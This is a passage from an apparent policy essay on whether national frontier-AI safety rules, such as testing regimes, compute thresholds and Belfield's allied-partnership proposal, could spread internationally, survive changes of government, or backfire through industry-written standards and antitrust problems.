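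Singapore has been more open but has produced less of a protocol. In April 2025, its government brought together about a hundred researchers from 11 countries, including staff of the leading American companies and academics from Chinese universities. Their *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after deployment. The document is public but does not bind developers. Its value lies more in who took part, since American and Chinese researchers agreed on a list of problems about a year before their governments announced the talks of 2026. Singapore could host the researchers partly because it has no frontier developer to favour. Its work on the Network's joint tests comes closer to a procedure that others could adopt.

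Trump posted the full White House accord online, so foreign governments can copy it. They would learn little from it about how to audit a model, because it is short and leaves auditing to the companies. The federal testing framework presumably contains more useful detail, but it is secret, and smaller American developers are unhappy about that too.

Domestic collaboration can make rules harder to share. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that developers currently grant access to their models at their own discretion, for one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The more an institute relies on such agreements, the less it may be able to tell another government. An institute with early access to every company's models would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, so it would have good reason to keep some findings secret. It could still publish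 which abilities it tests, how it scores them and what happens when a model fails. When an institute negotiates access, it should also ask for permission to share a standard summary with its foreign partners, because the developer will have less reason to agree once the tests are over.

### Do other countries have a reason to adopt it?

National rules can spread because a country's market is too big to ignore, because a country lends others the means to test AI systems, or because several governments adopt the same rule together.

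A large market can help a government spread its rules abroad without negotiating them. In 2012 the law professor Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect", after the way EU rules spread. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to build everything to the strictest standard than to make separate versions. Foreign governments may then copy the rule, sometimes at the request of companies that already comply with it. Bradford's conditions for the effect are a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot move elsewhere and a product that is expensive to split into versions. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to consumers in other countries, and many governments have since passed similar laws.

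The evidence for a Brussels effect in frontier AI is mixed. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive, and a developer that has tested a model for the European Commission can send the same results to anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the European Code of Practice. But a developer can easily vary a model's release date or features by region. In 2024, Meta refused to license the Llama 3.2 models that could process images to European companies and individuals. I suspect European tests would spread more easily than European delays, though delaying release may be the right response to a dangerous model.

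California, New York and South Korea all chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations rather than copy the EU's, which is a tenth as high. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure, and Belfield was already describing it as an emerging standard in 2024. The United States has had more influence on the threshold than the EU. Very few countries have a market large enough to try to shape rules abroad.

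**Helping other countries test AI.** A country with a good institute can help others build their own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations similar to Britain's in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and many of them had British help. Governments that borrow another country's software and training tend to adopt its methods too, so a protocol can become common practice before anyone signs it. There is demand for such help. Stanciuc reports that the leaders behind September's Call for Control wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

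An institute can share its methods more easily than its access to models. Anyone who uses those methods still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and in June 2026 the American export order showed that a government can take such access away overnight.

**Coalitions of middle powers.** Middle powers are countries with some economic and diplomatic weight but far less than the United States or China. Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore all signed the Call for Control, and some of them also joined the Paris Call, along with a few other middle powers. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign the September text but said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

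Even a coalition of twenty countries would have limited bargaining power, because its members could not easily do without the best models, but it could more credibly offer developers convenience. A developer may refuse most of twenty separate requests for tests, but it would have more reason to agree to one test that gave it access to twenty markets. The members would have to accept a common report and let one or two institutes do most of the testing, and none has yet promised to do so.

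*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. Britain would face a particular difficulty if it joined a campaign for mandatory testing. Some developers might become less willing to cooperate voluntarily, and the institute would then lose access before any law required them to provide it.

An American industry body would have trouble on all three routes. The Council on Foreign Relations expects governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let such a body set international standards. Giving these governments seats on its board might help, but the reported plans do not mention this.

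### Does it survive a change of government?

A Conservative government set up what is now Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2023, Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, and it continues under Burnham. Along the way, the institute changed its name and put more emphasis on security. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung as its vice-chair and as security adviser to an AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

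The American record is worse. Biden's order required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The government kept the testing institute but renamed it. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also survived, because legislators in California and New York put it in their laws and South Korea's government put it in a decree. A rule that other governments have copied can outlast the government that wrote it, so the third and fourth premises partly support each other.

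Statutes usually last longer than executive orders, and both last longer than a promise by six executives to a president. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies, while Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's bill would set a federal floor, a common minimum for the states. If it passed, foreign governments would have one American rule to compare with their own, and a future president could not simply revoke it.

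### Belfield's path from national rules to an allied project

Belfield's proposal, dated September 2024 and posted online in 2025, is the most detailed account of how national regulation might grow into international institutions. It begins with four requirements that each government could gradually tighten:

| What companies do first | What the government could require later |
|---|---|
| Give notice of a frontier training run | A risk assessment, and eventually approval before training starts |
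| Describe how they protect the model | Fixed security standards, with help from intelligence agencies |
| Report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs | Regular usage reports, audits and inspections |
| Share the results of their own safety tests | Independent tests, after which a regulator decides on release |

Companies that refused could lose the right to assemble large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield's international agency would then monitor the national systems, and a further agreement, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, would reserve the best chips for countries that complied. The members would start with a registry giving each chip a unique number, then add random audits and finally security features on the chips. This supplies the third premise, because countries would adopt the rules to get the hardware.

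The last part is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. Belfield justifies it largely by the cost of training. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a training run in 2030 could take 10,000 times as many. That would require tens of millions of chips, about five gigawatts of power (enough for a city of a million people) and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The partners would begin with a pilot project, expand it and merge the remaining projects into it. Belfield argues that the result could be safer and more legitimate than a race between companies or between single nations.

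The plan looked practical because each step built on something that existed in 2024, but some of those foundations have since gone, including the American reporting requirements. The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough or developers could spread training across many sites. The nearest thing to an allied partnership today is Pax Silica. Its members affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security in the *Pax Silica Declaration*, but access to the partnership's supply chains does not depend on a safety certificate. Governments have so far found it easier to cooperate on chips than on the conditions Belfield would attach to them.

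### How a national approach can backfire

Developers may end up writing their own rules. In June 2026, while Washington was still looking for a federal approach to frontier AI, OpenAI published a complete framework (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). A government with few experts can easily start from such a draft and change little of it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting his rivals write them. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. The planned Standards Authority would decide which models need evaluation, and it expects to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of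 the first round. Those developers could later be subject to standards they had no part in writing.

Governments cannot exclude the developers, who know the models best and would have to carry out the tests. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry pay for defining what counts as safe. As a warning about the alternative, it cites the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. FINRA uses another safeguard, giving public representatives a majority on its board. Neither measure is foolproof, because people move between regulators and companies, but together they would answer much of Gomez's complaint.

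Competition law is a less obvious problem. American and European law both restrict agreements between rivals, and three companies that agreed to hold back any model above a certain score would be agreeing to withhold a product from the market. Companies have used standards bodies to shut out competitors before. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep a plastic competitor out of its model code. Many states adopted the code as law, so the steel makers argued that they were only lobbying, but in 1988 the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity.

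None of this makes safety standards illegal. A body that is open to competitors and relies on published evidence has a fairly good defence, and the law treats government rules quite differently from private agreements. The three companies therefore take on more legal risk by going ahead without federal oversight. If they want to agree on limits to what they release, they would be wise to ask a regulator to set those limits.

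Rivals may also read a national safety programme as a bid for dominance. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all want the United States to lead whatever body sets the standards. After signing the White House accord, Amodei said that everyone had to work together to win the AI race and "win safely". Chinese officials would almost certainly notice the aim of winning. Belfield's plan has the same weakness, because it leaves agreements with adversaries until after the allies have pooled their projects. By then China would have spent years building its own chips and models in response.

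Supporters can reply that China will suspect American motives whatever Washington does, and that allies need a working system before they can offer it to anyone. These points have some merit, but they support sharing test procedures rather than restricting chips. A government could publish its tests and incident forms from the start and let any country use them without joining an alliance. Publishing them would give competitors little help in building a stronger model, and it would let other governments judge for themselves whether the rules are about safety.
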